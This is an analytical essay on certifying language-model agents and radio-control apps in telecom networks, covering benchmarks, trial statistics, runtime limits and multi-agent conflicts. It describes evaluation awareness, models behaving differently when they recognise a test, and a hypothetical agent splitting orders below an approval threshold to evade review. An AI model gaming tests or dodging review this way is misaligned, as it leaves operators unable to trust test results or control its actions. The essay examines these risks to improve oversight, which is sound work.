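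Suppliers can also try out their apps at PlugFests, the alliance's joint testing events. SUTD's *O-RAN Global PlugFest* page for autumn 2025 lists tests of integrated systems with controllers, xApps and rApps, on the theme of energy saving. A PlugFest helps engineers find faults, but taking part doesn't earn an app a certificate. In April 2024, the alliance's research group published a report on testing AI, but other groups write the binding specifications.

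I and colleagues propose going further for 6G. University test centres could run the same control software on different hardware, find out when it misses a deadline, and record how the radio responds. The alliance could use the results to specify a safe fallback, and commercial laboratories could repeat the test after each update to the software or the model. The test would cover late decisions, which are easier to define than bad decisions that arrive on time.

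A test centre could also check for bad decisions. For example, it could emulate a cell with no overlapping neighbour, leave it without traffic for an hour, and see whether an energy-saving xApp switches it off. An emulated phone could then try to call the emergency services. Most of the equipment for this exists. The alliance's members would still have to agree on what counts as a fail, and those that sell energy-saving software would have a commercial interest in how strict the rule was.

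## Can an agent that learns and varies its behaviour be certified?

A test centre could check whether an energy-saving xApp switches off a cell that has no overlapping neighbour. If the xApp followed fixed rules, one pass would be good evidence of how it will behave in use, because the same version would do the same thing next time. An agent that runs on a language model might decide differently on the next run, and a month later it might be running on another model. The NGMN Alliance warns that a certified agent may no longer pass the certification after learning and adapting.

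### Why a pass can mislead

An agent's behaviour varies between runs because language models usually pick each word partly at random. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by running three agents three times each through 200 troubleshooting scenarios on eight emulated networks. Another language model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 1. In 8% of agent-scenario pairs, the score differed by at least 0.5 between runs, which is usually the difference between a right and a wrong diagnosis. A laboratory that ran each scenario once would have passed or failed some of these agents by luck.

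Conformance tests also rely on a specification that lists the permitted messages, but nobody can list every situation an agent will meet or every way a customer might describe a problem. In 72 of the scenarios, the network was healthy and a customer's ticket reported a fault that didn't exist. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrongly reported a fault in 11% of the runs in which it gave an answer. The researchers then rewrote the tickets in five styles without changing the networks. When the customer sounded unsure and gave no addresses or device names, Claude Code's false alarms rose to 74%, and in about half the runs it used up its allowed steps without answering. A certificate based on the original tickets would not have reflected these failures.

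The agent can also change after the test, when its supplier replaces the model or the operator changes its instructions or tools. An agent that keeps notes on past repairs changes its own behaviour, even if its model stays the same. Accuracy can also decline without any software change, for example when a new housing estate or stadium alters network traffic. Engineers call this gradual decline model drift.

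The last difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AI developers' system cards from 2026 describe models that showed signs of recognising tests, and it is often unclear how much this inflated the results. A laboratory network would probably be easy to recognise because it has tidy device names, artificial traffic and only one fault at a time. Training may have rewarded extra care in situations that look like tests, so a model could behave differently in them without planning to deceive anyone.

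Certifiers have already dealt with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. European regulators later added road tests.

### What telecom agents score today

The hardest recent test of telecom agents, *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Huawei. It contains 234 tasks adapted from real maintenance cases. In 126, the agent must find the root causes of a fault, and in the other 108 it must work out the path traffic takes through the network. The agent types commands, and the test software replays outputs that engineers recorded from several manufacturers' equipment.

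Fifteen engineers, averaging about 20 years' experience, wrote the tasks. Other experts then solved each one without seeing the answer. The team began with 359 candidate tasks and dropped those on which the author and reviewer could not agree.

| | Root causes correct | Paths correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 81% | 96% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 48% | 88% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 32% |
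| Hermes Agent with Qwen3.7-Max | 25% | 41% |
| Hermes Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17% | 27% |

Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. The tasks are also difficult, and each took the experts 40 to 60 minutes. An agent should make far fewer mistakes on routine load balancing.

A more lasting concern may be how little evidence supported some of the correct answers. Codex solved 60 of the root-cause tasks, but in 47 of them it had not run all the checks that the experts considered necessary. Yan and colleagues accepted only one set of checks per task, so they may have marked down some sound reasoning. Still, an agent that reaches the right answer on too little evidence may fail when the network is slightly different. On 19 tasks tested both ways, Codex got 74% right with a command that revealed the fault directly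 and 37% without it.

The agents in *FaulT-Bench* did much better on real faults, averaging 0.93 out of 1 when the ticket was accurate, even though they ran on older models. The networks in *FaulT-Bench* had between 4 and 32 devices and ran open-source routing software, whereas *CTBench* mixes equipment from different manufacturers. An agent could therefore look ready for deployment on one benchmark and unfit on the other, and a supplier allowed to choose the benchmark would have an obvious reason to pick the one on which its agent scored higher.

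Agents with better diagnostic tools still raised false alarms. An agent called SADE, which used the same Claude model as Claude Code but added troubleshooting playbooks, reported faults on 24% of healthy networks, more than twice Claude Code's rate. Tseng and colleagues found that the agents usually disproved the customer's complaint, then kept looking until they found something harmless to blame. Earlier network benchmarks could not reveal this because they always contained a fault.

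Neither benchmark shows whether an agent can safely repair a live network. In *CTBench* the agent cannot change anything, and in *FaulT-Bench* it only proposes a repair, which the scoring model grades. *TeleCom-Bench* (2026) covers more of the job, dividing it into six steps from recognising what the operator wants to proposing a solution. Even if an agent got each step right 98% of the time, it would get all six right only 89% of the time, assuming the errors were independent.

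GSMA has opened a testbed where its members can compare ten language models on simulated network problems. It offers four ready-made agents, for network planning, capacity, fault-finding and overall management. The comparison should help an operator decide what to buy. But GSMA has announced no pass mark, so a good result does not certify a product.

### How many clean trials would be enough?

Suppose an agent fails on any one action with probability *p*, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence finds the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

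(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures at that rate, with 50,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 a day |
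| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 every 20 days |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean five failures a day for a busy agent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the failures are. Five badly chosen antenna tilts might annoy a few hundred people, but five wrong changes to the core network could cause a national emergency.

Any failure makes the test longer. If one of 30,000 trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.6 in 10,000, and the tester would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it down to 1 in 10,000.

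A supplier could feasibly run even millions of trials. One pass through *FaulT-Bench* took 600 runs, about 59 hours on a single workstation and about $165 in model fees. At that rate, 30,000 runs would take four months and cost about $8,000. Three million would cost about $800,000 and take 34 years on one workstation, or four months on a hundred.

Making the trials independent is much harder. A laboratory might reach 30,000 by running 200 scenarios 150 times each. Repeats of one scenario tend to end the same way, so they add less information than new scenarios would. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates the number of independent trials that the data are really worth:

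effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of repeats per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (always the same result). If ρ is only 0.1, the 30,000 trials count as about 1,900 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate weakens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 630. If ρ is 1, they count as 200, and the laboratory can only rule out failure rates above 1.5%. It would learn more from new scenarios than from further repeats, but experts have to write new scenarios, whereas workstations can run the repeats.

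The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. If an agent recognised nine tenths of the trials as tests and took special care in them, only the other 3,000 would measure its ordinary behaviour. The bound would then be 1 in 1,000, but the tester would not know that.

Strictly, the trial count restarts at zero when the model changes. Four months of testing on one workstation is about the gap between Anthropic's recent numbered versions, so a slow laboratory could finish its report as the next model comes out. The old trials keep some value after a small update, but nobody can reliably measure how much. An update that improves a language model's diagnosis may also make it worse at something the update was not meant to affect.

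### What 3GPP did with learned radio functions

3GPP's radio groups have already dealt with a smaller version of this problem. Their Release 18 study, TR 38.843, considered using machine learning on the link between phone and base station to report radio conditions, choose beams and locate the phone.

A 5G base station can concentrate its signal into narrow beams, and the phone normally measures them all to find the strongest. Measuring 32 beams takes time and power, so the phone might instead measure eight and a trained model might predict which of the 32 is best.

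The companies in the study tested whether such models generalise to conditions unlike those in their training data. They compared models trained in the same type of environment as the test, in a different one, and in a mixture of environments. Accuracy often fell in unfamiliar conditions, and mixed training usually recovered much of the loss.

The study also described checks made while the model is in use. The phone can occasionally measure all 32 beams to see whether the prediction was right. If the model is wrong too often, the network can switch to another model or fall back to the older method, in which the phone measures every beam. Release 19 then included specifications for beam prediction and positioning.

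Compressing the phone's reports on radio conditions proved harder and remained under study in Release 19. One model in the phone compresses each report, and another in the base station, perhaps from a different supplier, restores it. A laboratory testing the phone must therefore supply a model to restore the reports, and the test result depends on whose model it uses. Members considered using the phone maker's model, using the base-station supplier's, or writing one into the specification. Testers would face the same choice with an agent that works with other companies' agents.

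This is the closest precedent in telecom standards for certifying an agent, and it is somewhat encouraging. 3GPP accepted that a laboratory test was not enough and combined it with monitoring and a fallback. But beam prediction is an unusually easy case, because the phone can determine the correct beam within a fraction of a second, the old method is always available, and a wrong beam causes only a moment of poor signal.

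It may take weeks to show that an agent's diagnosis was wrong, and by then its repair may have cut people off. Engineers can take over only if the operator still employs enough of them, they are well practised, and they are available when needed. The beam-selection precedent therefore fits some agents better than others. The nbn agent that counters atmospheric ducting does a narrow job with a measurable result, and it can undo its actions. A supervisor agent that coordinates repairs across the whole network does a job much less like choosing a beam.

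### Trials on a twin, then on the network

The NGMN Alliance wants digital twins to become a mandatory step in validating agents. A twin allows thousands of trials without endangering anyone, and it can simulate storms and equipment failures that an operator would not create on purpose. It is most useful if it responds to what the agent does. The networks in *FaulT-Bench* run real routing software and respond to the agent's actions, whereas *CTBench* replays the same outputs whatever the agent does.

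Even a good digital twin repeats its mistakes in every trial. Suppose its coverage map wrongly shows a second cell serving the mountain road. An agent could then switch off the first cell in three million trials without a recorded failure, and cut off the road on its first night in the real network. An operator should therefore also test the twin by comparing its predictions with what happened after past changes.

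Staged autonomy moves the trials into the live network. The NGMN Alliance suggests starting an agent under human supervision, or letting it act in a small area, and giving it more freedom as it proves itself. This deals with several of the difficulties, because the situations are real and the model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested. Evidence also builds up quickly, since an agent that takes 50,000 actions a day would reach 30,000 in under 15 hours.

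But those 30,000 actions would be far from independent, because they would share one night's weather, traffic and software. The operator could learn little from a quiet month about how the agent would behave in a storm. The operator would also need to identify the failures. At one minute per action, reviewing a day's actions would take about 104 engineers working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing a random sample of 500 a day would be more realistic, but it would take 60 days to cover 30,000 actions.

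The reviewers would make mistakes as well. In *CTBench*, experienced engineers got 19% of the root causes wrong, so their approval cannot confirm that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 actions. Where outcomes can be measured soon enough, they are better evidence than approval. The operator can check whether calls stopped dropping and whether the alarm came back.

### Trust scores and runtime limits

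Under the NGMN Alliance's proposals, an agent would also have a trust score based on its past performance, weighted towards recent behaviour, and would get more responsibility if the score was high. This is sensible in principle, but a single score could hide how little evidence there is about the actions that matter most. An agent might have made a million successful load-balancing changes but only 30 changes to the core. Even if all 30 succeeded, the rule of three would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. An operator should therefore keep a separate record for each type of action, and should not trust an agent with dangerous actions because it has succeeded at easy ones.

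The alliance also wants an agent to keep the same identity throughout its life so that its history stays attached to it, which helps with accountability. But if the supplier has since replaced the model, the agent's good record belongs to software that is no longer running.

Sharma and colleagues propose a shared trust record for agents' tools. Bad behaviour, such as giving contradictory advice under identical conditions, lowers a tool's trust state in steps. The loss also spreads to tools and agents that depend on that tool, but it weakens with each further link so that one fault does not shut down everything.

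Runtime assurance means checking and limiting an agent while it works. In the NGMN Alliance's design, one filter screens requests before they reach a policy engine, and another screens the resulting commands before they reach the network. TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy* describes a project with a similar idea, shown at the forum's DTW Ignite event in 2026. The system admits only approved agents, checks each action against the operator's policies and keeps evidence of critical decisions. Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier design that more readily accepts changes that are small and expected to bring a large improvement.

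Runtime limits are probably the best of these answers, because a laboratory can certify the limit even if it cannot certify the agent. A program that prevents the agent from switching off more than two of a district's 40 cells at once can be simple. Engineers can read it, send it thousands of commands and expect the same response every time. A cap on the total also limits the harm from a series of commands that are each acceptable alone. And if the worst permitted action is mild, the operator can accept more uncertainty about how often the agent fails.

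The operator still has to know which limits it needs, and tight limits can block useful changes. After a storm, an agent might have good reason to reconfigure 20 cells in a few minutes. A cap written for an ordinary night would stop it when customers most needed the changes, unless an engineer could lift the cap quickly.

### From confidence to evidence

After a failure, an operator can use audit logs to see what happened and help prevent the next one, though the logs don't prevent the first. They may also help with certification, because a tester can use them to check whether an agent gathered enough evidence before it acted. TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust* reports that when one agent hands work to another, no consistent trail of evidence survives. A second project at DTW Ignite set out to fix this with A2A-T, TM Forum's protocol for telecom agents.

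A careful-looking log is not enough to certify an agent either. On healthy networks in *FaulT-Bench*, the scoring model rated SADE's reasoning highest of the three agents, at 0.93 out of 1, but SADE also raised the most false alarms. An auditor reading its logs would have found methodical work that was well supported by observations but reached the wrong conclusion.

Most operators have little evidence to show an auditor. *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* (Newman) describes a survey by TM Forum and IBM of decision-makers at 130 operators. Of these, 72% were confident their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence that an outsider could review. One operator's chief AI officer said boards had never been so willing to accept risk, if it led to a press release about AI.

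The survey found a gap between having rules for AI and proving that the systems followed them. It did not find that operators were deploying AI faster than they could write rules for it. Newman argues that periodic statements from auditors will not work for autonomous systems, and that operators need continuous monitoring. TM Forum stands to gain from this argument because it plans to sell a certification in this area, but the benchmark results point to the same conclusion.

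In September, TM Forum urged operators to limit AI agents' authority and verify what the agents do, according to *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026). In November, Pearce reported that TM Forum wanted trust to be backed by proof. It is also developing AI trust levels, which would require more evidence from operations as autonomy increases. Its autonomy levels lack this requirement.

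TM Forum will offer its Trustworthy AI Governance Certification in partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* says the certification will build on a comparison of operators' governance and trust procedures. Judging by that description, it will certify how an operator manages its agents rather than how any one agent behaves. GSMA's equipment security scheme audits suppliers in a similar way. Such a certificate can remain valid after a change of model, but a well-run operator can still deploy a bad agent.

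### A driver's licence for agents

The NGMN Alliance notes that the industry is discussing "AI agent driver's licenses", though it counts certification among the questions still under debate. The comparison is partly misleading. A driving test can be short because people are fairly alike, and someone who parks well and stops at red lights in one town will almost certainly do so in the next. Passing a short test is weaker evidence about an agent, which may handle a clearly worded trouble ticket but fail on a vague one.

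The conditions attached to a driving licence carry over better to agents. A licence covers certain vehicles, expires, and can be lost through bad driving. An agent's licence could name the model version, the tools it may use, the actions it may take and the limits that must be in force while it runs. ITU-T's Recommendation *Autonomous networks* (2023) provides a basis for this by treating initially establishing trust and maintaining it as separate subjects.

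The licence would also need to say what triggers a new test. A new model should probably require a full retest, while a reworded instruction might require only a shorter set of scenarios that the agent has failed before. A rise in failures, or a gap between the agent's behaviour in tests and in live use, should also trigger one, even if nobody has knowingly changed anything. For this to work, the operator must be able to stop an outside AI company from replacing the model without notice.

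An agent that learns continuously has no obvious moment for a retest. The simplest solution is to keep the agent fixed in the live network and release what it has learned as a tested update every few months. This would give up some of the benefit of learning. The NGMN Alliance lists self-modification in live networks as another unsettled question.

Suspending an agent's licence would also have wider effects than suspending a driver's, which takes only one driver off the road. If testers found a serious fault in a widely used model, every agent running on it would have the same fault, and operators might have to switch them all off on the same day.

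## Do agents that pass their tests alone stay safe together?

A licence would cover a single agent, but a live network may run dozens of agents and apps that change the same cells. Two of them can each pass every test alone and still cause an outage together. Most of the evidence comes from xApps and rApps, the optimisation apps on O-RAN's radio controller. These apps are simpler than language-model agents, but they share a network in the same way.

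### Two apps and two cells

Suppose two neighbouring cells have equal capacity, with cell A at 90% load and cell B at 20%. A load-balancing app starts moving phones from A to B, aiming for about 55% on each. An energy-saving app, which switches off any cell below 25% load, reads B's load before the first phones arrive and switches B off. B's phones then connect to A, raising its load to 110% of capacity, so about one eleventh of the traffic gets no service.

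Both apps could have passed laboratory tests. The laboratory might have tested the load balancer with every cell active, and the energy saver next to a cell with enough spare capacity to take on B's traffic. Every message also conforms to O-RAN's interface specifications, because moving a phone and putting a cell to sleep are both valid commands.

Having the energy saver check that A has room before B goes to sleep would prevent this overload, but apps that check first can still overload a cell. Suppose A is at 60% of capacity. The energy saver is about to add 20 points by moving B's traffic to A, and the load balancer is about to add another 25 from a third cell. If both apps check before either acts, each counts the same 40 spare points and finds enough room, and A ends up at 105%.

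### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN ALLIANCE distinguishes three types of conflict. The examples in the table follow *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers.

| Type | What the apps do | Example | When an operator can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Change the same setting | One app makes phones switch cells sooner, and another makes them switch later | Before the commands take effect |
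| Indirect | Change different settings that affect the same area of operation | One app tilts an antenna while another adjusts when phones switch cells, and both move the boundary between the cells | Beforehand, if somebody has recorded the link |
| Implicit | Pursue different goals that interfere in a way nobody had recorded | One app turns off part of a cell's capacity, and another finds its video users slowing down for no apparent reason | Usually only after performance drops |

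In a direct conflict, the later command replaces the earlier one, and the controller doesn't notify the app whose command was replaced. That app detects no improvement and sends its command again, so the setting can switch back and forth indefinitely.

The overload at cell A involves two different settings. It is an indirect conflict if the operator has recorded that both affect A's load, and an implicit one if nobody has. The classification therefore depends on what engineers already know. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, complain that the alliance's definitions make the two types hard to tell apart. Laboratories that classified these conflicts differently could report different results for the same apps.

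Such conflicts occurred before O-RAN in 4G networks, where automatic load balancing and handover control worked against each other. One supplier usually wrote both, so it could list the interactions in advance. In O-RAN, the apps may come from rival companies, which generally don't show each other their code, so nobody has a full list of the interactions.

### Measuring and predicting the damage

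In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) tested apps on Colosseum, an emulator set to reproduce real radio conditions in a district of Rome. One base station served six phones in three slices, which are shares of a network set aside for different kinds of service. The researchers ran each app alone and built a statistical profile of its decisions and their effects. Their software compares the profiles of two apps and scores the severity of the conflict between them from 0 to 1. The operator sets a maximum score, and the software keeps out any app that exceeds it.

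Broadband users lost about 16% of their throughput, the amount of data delivered per second, even when the two apps running together had similar goals. When the goals conflicted, the loss reached about 30%. These apps picked their settings at random around a fixed average, so the figures are a poor guide to the losses commercial apps would cause. In a separate demonstration, an app for maximising throughput ran alongside one for saving energy. Throughput was about half what it was with the throughput app alone, and the network used more radio capacity than with the energy-saving app alone, so neither app achieved its goal.

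The damage also depended on traffic. The slice for urgent messages was hardly affected, because it carried so little data that even a small allocation was enough. Two apps could therefore pass a joint test on a quiet network and clash on a busy one.

A severity score doesn't tell an operator how slow its network will become. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, estimate this without running the apps together. When two apps control the same setting, the network follows whichever command came last, so the app that sends commands more often has more influence. If app *i* sends a command every τᵢ seconds, its weight is:

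wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/τⱼ)

The prediction is a weighted average of the two apps' separate profiles. With intervals of 2 and 10 seconds, the weights are five sixths and one sixth.

The team tested this with an energy saver and a throughput app at three combinations of action intervals. It measured the largest gap between the predicted and actual distributions, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The gap never exceeded 0.17 for throughput, but for the radio capacity that the apps allocated, it reached 0.45 when the energy saver acted every 2 seconds and the throughput app every 10. The energy saver always left enough capacity to meet users' requests and changed it in small steps, so the network rarely reached the low allocations in the energy saver's solo profile.

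The method assumes that an app makes much the same decisions alongside other apps as it does alone, and the researchers warn that it may be less accurate when apps react strongly to one another. It has been tried only on a direct conflict between two apps. A language-model agent responds to whatever it finds in the network, including the effects of other agents, so a profile of the agent running alone would probably be a poor guide to how it behaves among others.

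Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz studied how to recognise conflicts in a running network. They generated artificial logs for 5 to 50 apps, labelled the events with a fixed set of rules, and trained neural networks to reproduce the labels. They then simulated 13 cells in central Dublin with 117 phones and two apps, one to save energy and one to manage handovers. The neural networks classified an event in about 0.12 milliseconds, compared with 0.41 for the rules, and the best of them agreed with the rules every time.

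This improves speed but not judgement, because the neural networks learned from answers the rules supplied. If the rules had misclassified a conflict, the networks would have learned the same mistake. The system also responded only after throughput had fallen. In the demonstration, the energy saver cut transmission power, and throughput stayed below its target for ten seconds before the system confirmed a conflict and chose a compromise. Ten seconds of slow video is tolerable, but a delay that long in connecting an emergency call is more serious.

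### Why testing every pair is not enough

An experiment on real radio equipment shows how three apps can fail together when any two would work. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) used five phones and one cell. One app divided the cell's capacity among three slices and, by design, never gave out more than 100%. Three copies of another app each guaranteed 40% of the cell to one phone. Any two guarantees total 80%, which fits, but all three total 120%.

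In 17 minutes, the detector logged 49 episodes of this overbooking, 147 episodes in which one phone's guarantee exceeded its slice's share, and 11 in which a slice's share kept changing. The researchers set up these conflicts deliberately, so the counts don't show how common they are in practice. But a tester who checked the guarantees two at a time against the cell's total capacity would have passed all three pairs.

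For *n* apps, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more. The last column assumes ten minutes per test, the minimum length of a run in the 2026 prediction experiments.

| Apps | Pairs | Combinations of two or more | Time to test every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 7 days |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 | 20 years |

These times cover only one traffic pattern and one set of command intervals. If a supplier updates one of ten apps, 511 of the 1,013 combinations include the new version.

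An operator can reduce the testing by covering only the ten apps it runs, but the active combination changes during the day, since an energy saver may act only at night and a load balancer only when cells are crowded. The operator can also skip combinations whose apps have no settings or cells in common, though this could miss the implicit conflicts. A certification laboratory has a harder job, because it doesn't know which apps each operator will buy. According to the survey by Wadud and colleagues, Ericsson markets its directory as offering hundreds of rApps. An interoperability badge doesn't cover these combinations either, because it applies only to one tested pair of products.

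### What O-RAN specifies

Several groups in the alliance have worked on conflicts, and Wadud and colleagues summarise the results in their paper on AI-based management. One group's reports cover conflicts between rApps' policies or configuration changes before those changes or policies reach the network. An operator can rank its performance goals, and the system can then accept one request, reject them all, postpone a decision or notify someone. Another group's reports define the three conflict types for xApps and outline how a controller should detect, resolve and avoid them.

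| Where the conflict arises | What O-RAN provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Between rApps | Priorities and ways to accept, reject or postpone requests | The operator's priorities |
| Between xApps on one controller | Definitions and outline procedures | The detection method and how to evaluate it |
| Between an rApp and an xApp | Little detailed treatment | How to stop a fast app from undoing a slower app's policy |
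| Between apps on different controllers | No specification | Coordination through management systems or private agreements |

The reports deliberately leave out algorithms and evaluation methods, so two suppliers could both follow the procedures even if one's controller caught nearly every conflict and the other's caught half. As with energy saving, the alliance has left suppliers to compete on the algorithm. That is harder to justify here, because managing conflicts involves choosing between competitors' products. A company that sold both the controller and some of the apps could favour its own apps, and customers would struggle to prove this without a common test.

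The alliance could standardise such a test without choosing an algorithm. For example, it could publish recorded conflicts and require a controller to detect a minimum share of them. But the survey found no labelled collection of real conflicts, and little work on checking whether resolving a conflict had helped.

### When the apps are language-model agents

Conflict detection usually begins with a list of the settings each app controls. In *PACIFISTA*, the developer supplies this list. A language-model agent could choose different tools for each job, so its list would have to include everything it had permission to change. Two agents with broad permissions would then have potential conflicts almost everywhere, and the list would no longer help an operator decide which combinations to test.

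The experiments on groups of agents come from individual research teams, not rival suppliers, and some are outside telecoms. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), agents for two network slices negotiated over bandwidth and computing power. Agents that ignored uncertainty mostly saved 26% to 30% of energy but failed to meet their service targets. More cautious agents met their targets reliably but mostly saved 2% to 15%. An operator that chose an agent by its energy savings would have picked one that missed its service targets.

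Agents can also double-book capacity, as the two apps did with cell A. *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing* (2026) describes tests with up to 20 agents sharing edge computers, which process data close to its users. With five agents, a single round of bidding resolved none of the conflicts and allocated more capacity than existed. Several rounds, with capacity reserved after each award, eliminated the overbooking even when the agents followed fixed rules. Reserving capacity accounted for most of the improvement. Adding a language model improved the overall result by about 22% with five agents but only 4% with 20, and it slowed decisions.

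Agents that can't negotiate have to guess what the others will do. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) compared seven models on a task, unrelated to telecoms, in which a team divides up goals. Agents on several of the models agreed on how to resolve a conflict more than 90% of the time. Teams using the two Llama models finished later on average than teams using a simple method with no language model. An operator with several suppliers needs to know how well agents on different models would agree, which these results don't show because they are for each model separately.

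### Can an arbiter, priorities or a shared twin contain the problem?

A central arbiter could examine every request before it reaches the network. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration*. They simulated a network with 300 mobile devices and 17 xApps, each of which had improved its own target when it ran alone. A language-model agent chose which apps to run for each new request from the operator, while still meeting the commitments made for earlier requests. If the network missed a target, a second agent diagnosed the cause and the first tried again.

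The system met every target in an average of nine out of ten test cases. Of the 29 new requests, six were impossible by design, and the system accepted an average of 15.4. A version of the *PACIFISTA* method with a strict conflict limit met the targets in six cases, but only by accepting no new requests. With a looser limit, it accepted one request and met the targets in one case. In these tests, an arbiter that could revise its decisions was more useful than a single check before deployment.

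But Li and colleagues' arbiter learns partly from failed attempts. Before deployment, it treats implicit conflicts only as risks, because the apps' descriptions don't reveal them. It needed about two attempts per case, so on average it missed a target about once before it found a combination that worked. These failures are harmless in a simulation, but in a live network customers would suffer the effects of each one. The choice of model also mattered. In one difficult case, the system succeeded in all five runs with GPT-OSS 120B but in only one of five with Qwen 72B. An arbiter like this would itself need the kind of testing that is hard to do for other agents.

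Operator priorities are simpler and more predictable. If maintaining service outranks saving energy, the controller can block a command to put cell B to sleep while the load balancer is using it. This works well for direct conflicts and recorded indirect ones. It doesn't work for implicit conflicts, because nothing prompts the controller to compare the two commands.

Another weakness of arbiters that bargain between apps is that many rely on each app to report how much it would gain from a setting, and an app can do better by exaggerating. In their survey, Wadud and colleagues found no method for radio networks that made honesty the best strategy. This matters more once competing companies supply the apps. In *Symbiotic Agents* (2025), customers' agents negotiate their share of a 5G network through a mediator, which their prompt describes as "a trusted entity". Rival suppliers would want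 stronger evidence that the mediator can be trusted.

Agents may also find ways around an arbiter. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that splits large orders into $9,999 pieces because anything above $10,000 needs approval. A network agent could similarly divide a risky change into steps too small to trigger a review.

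A shared digital twin would let an operator try the combined changes first. It could catch the overload at cell A if it received both apps' plans before either acted. One system in the survey uses a twin to try 21 compromises between two requested power levels. If the twin's predictions become unreliable, the system returns to the best setting it has already tried. This is a sensible safeguard, but the twin must also be fast enough. Ten simultaneous requests produce 1,023 possible sets to approve, and an xApp may need an answer within a fraction of a second. A twin of one controller's area would also miss commands from an adjacent controller.

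Runtime limits, such as a cap on sleeping cells, are also the best protection against conflicts that nobody predicted. But they have to apply to all agents together, because separate limits add up. If each agent may put two cells in a district to sleep, five agents can put ten to sleep. A shared limit of two would hold regardless of how many agents there were or which companies had built them.

A standard could also define a reservation message that an app uses to claim spare capacity before it acts and to release it afterwards. In the first example, cell A would have rejected the energy saver's claim for 20 points because it had only 10 left. In the second, whichever app sent its claim later would have had to wait. A laboratory could test whether an app makes such claims and holds off when one is rejected. Reservations would not help with side effects that nobody had thought to measure.

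## How well have telecom standards protected the public before?

Reservation messages and shared limits for agents are still mostly ideas, so they have no safety record. But telecom standards have been used for decades to protect phone users from other dangers. They have worked fairly well at limiting the radio energy that phones give off, but several of their security designs have protected users poorly. They did little to prevent the recent outages that cut people off from emergency services.

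### Limits on radio exposure

A phone's radio waves slightly warm the user's body. Engineers measure this as the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power that each kilogram of tissue absorbs. The European limit is 2 watts per kilogram (W/kg) for the head and trunk and 4 W/kg for the limbs, including the hand holding the phone.

Several organisations share the work of limiting radio exposure from phones. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific body that does not sell phones, recommends the limits, and EU governments adopted them in 1999. European standards bodies specify how to measure exposure from a phone. The manufacturer arranges the measurements and usually submits them to an officially recognised assessor. Regulators then check some of the phones on sale.

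The limb limit is based on 40 W/kg, the level at which tissue in an arm or leg could warm by about 5°C. The public limit is a tenth of that because the science is uncertain, people differ, and most users don't know how much energy they are absorbing. ICNIRP kept these values when it revised its guidelines in 2020 and added limits for the higher frequencies that 5G can use.

In the laboratory, engineers place the phone against a model of the head or body filled with a liquid that absorbs radio energy as flesh does. The phone transmits continuously at maximum power for six minutes. In normal use, it transmits for about half of a voice call and rarely more than 10% of the time during data use, according to *Résultats 2024 des contrôles de surveillance du marché des terminaux mobiles* (2025) by France's radio regulator, ANFR. The test therefore overstates most people's exposure.

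For years, however, phones could comply with the rules and still exceed the limit in somebody's pocket. Until 2016, manufacturers could choose any test distance up to 25 mm between the phone and the model of the trunk, and most phones met the limit at 15 mm. People had meanwhile begun carrying phones in jacket pockets. Between 2012 and 2016, ANFR tested nearly 300 phones at 5 mm or in contact with the model. A large proportion exceeded 2 W/kg, and some exceeded 7 W/kg in contact, according to *Exposure to mobile telephones carried close to the body* (2019) by ANSES, France's health and safety agency.

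European rules now cap the distance between phone and body in tests at 5 mm. Since 2017, ANFR's median trunk reading has stayed between 0.89 and 1.23 W/kg, although better power management in phones probably explains part of this. ANSES found limited evidence that exposure above 2 W/kg affects brain activity, all of it from animals or cell cultures, and recommended testing phones in contact with the body. In June 2025, ANFR still described contact testing as a possible change.

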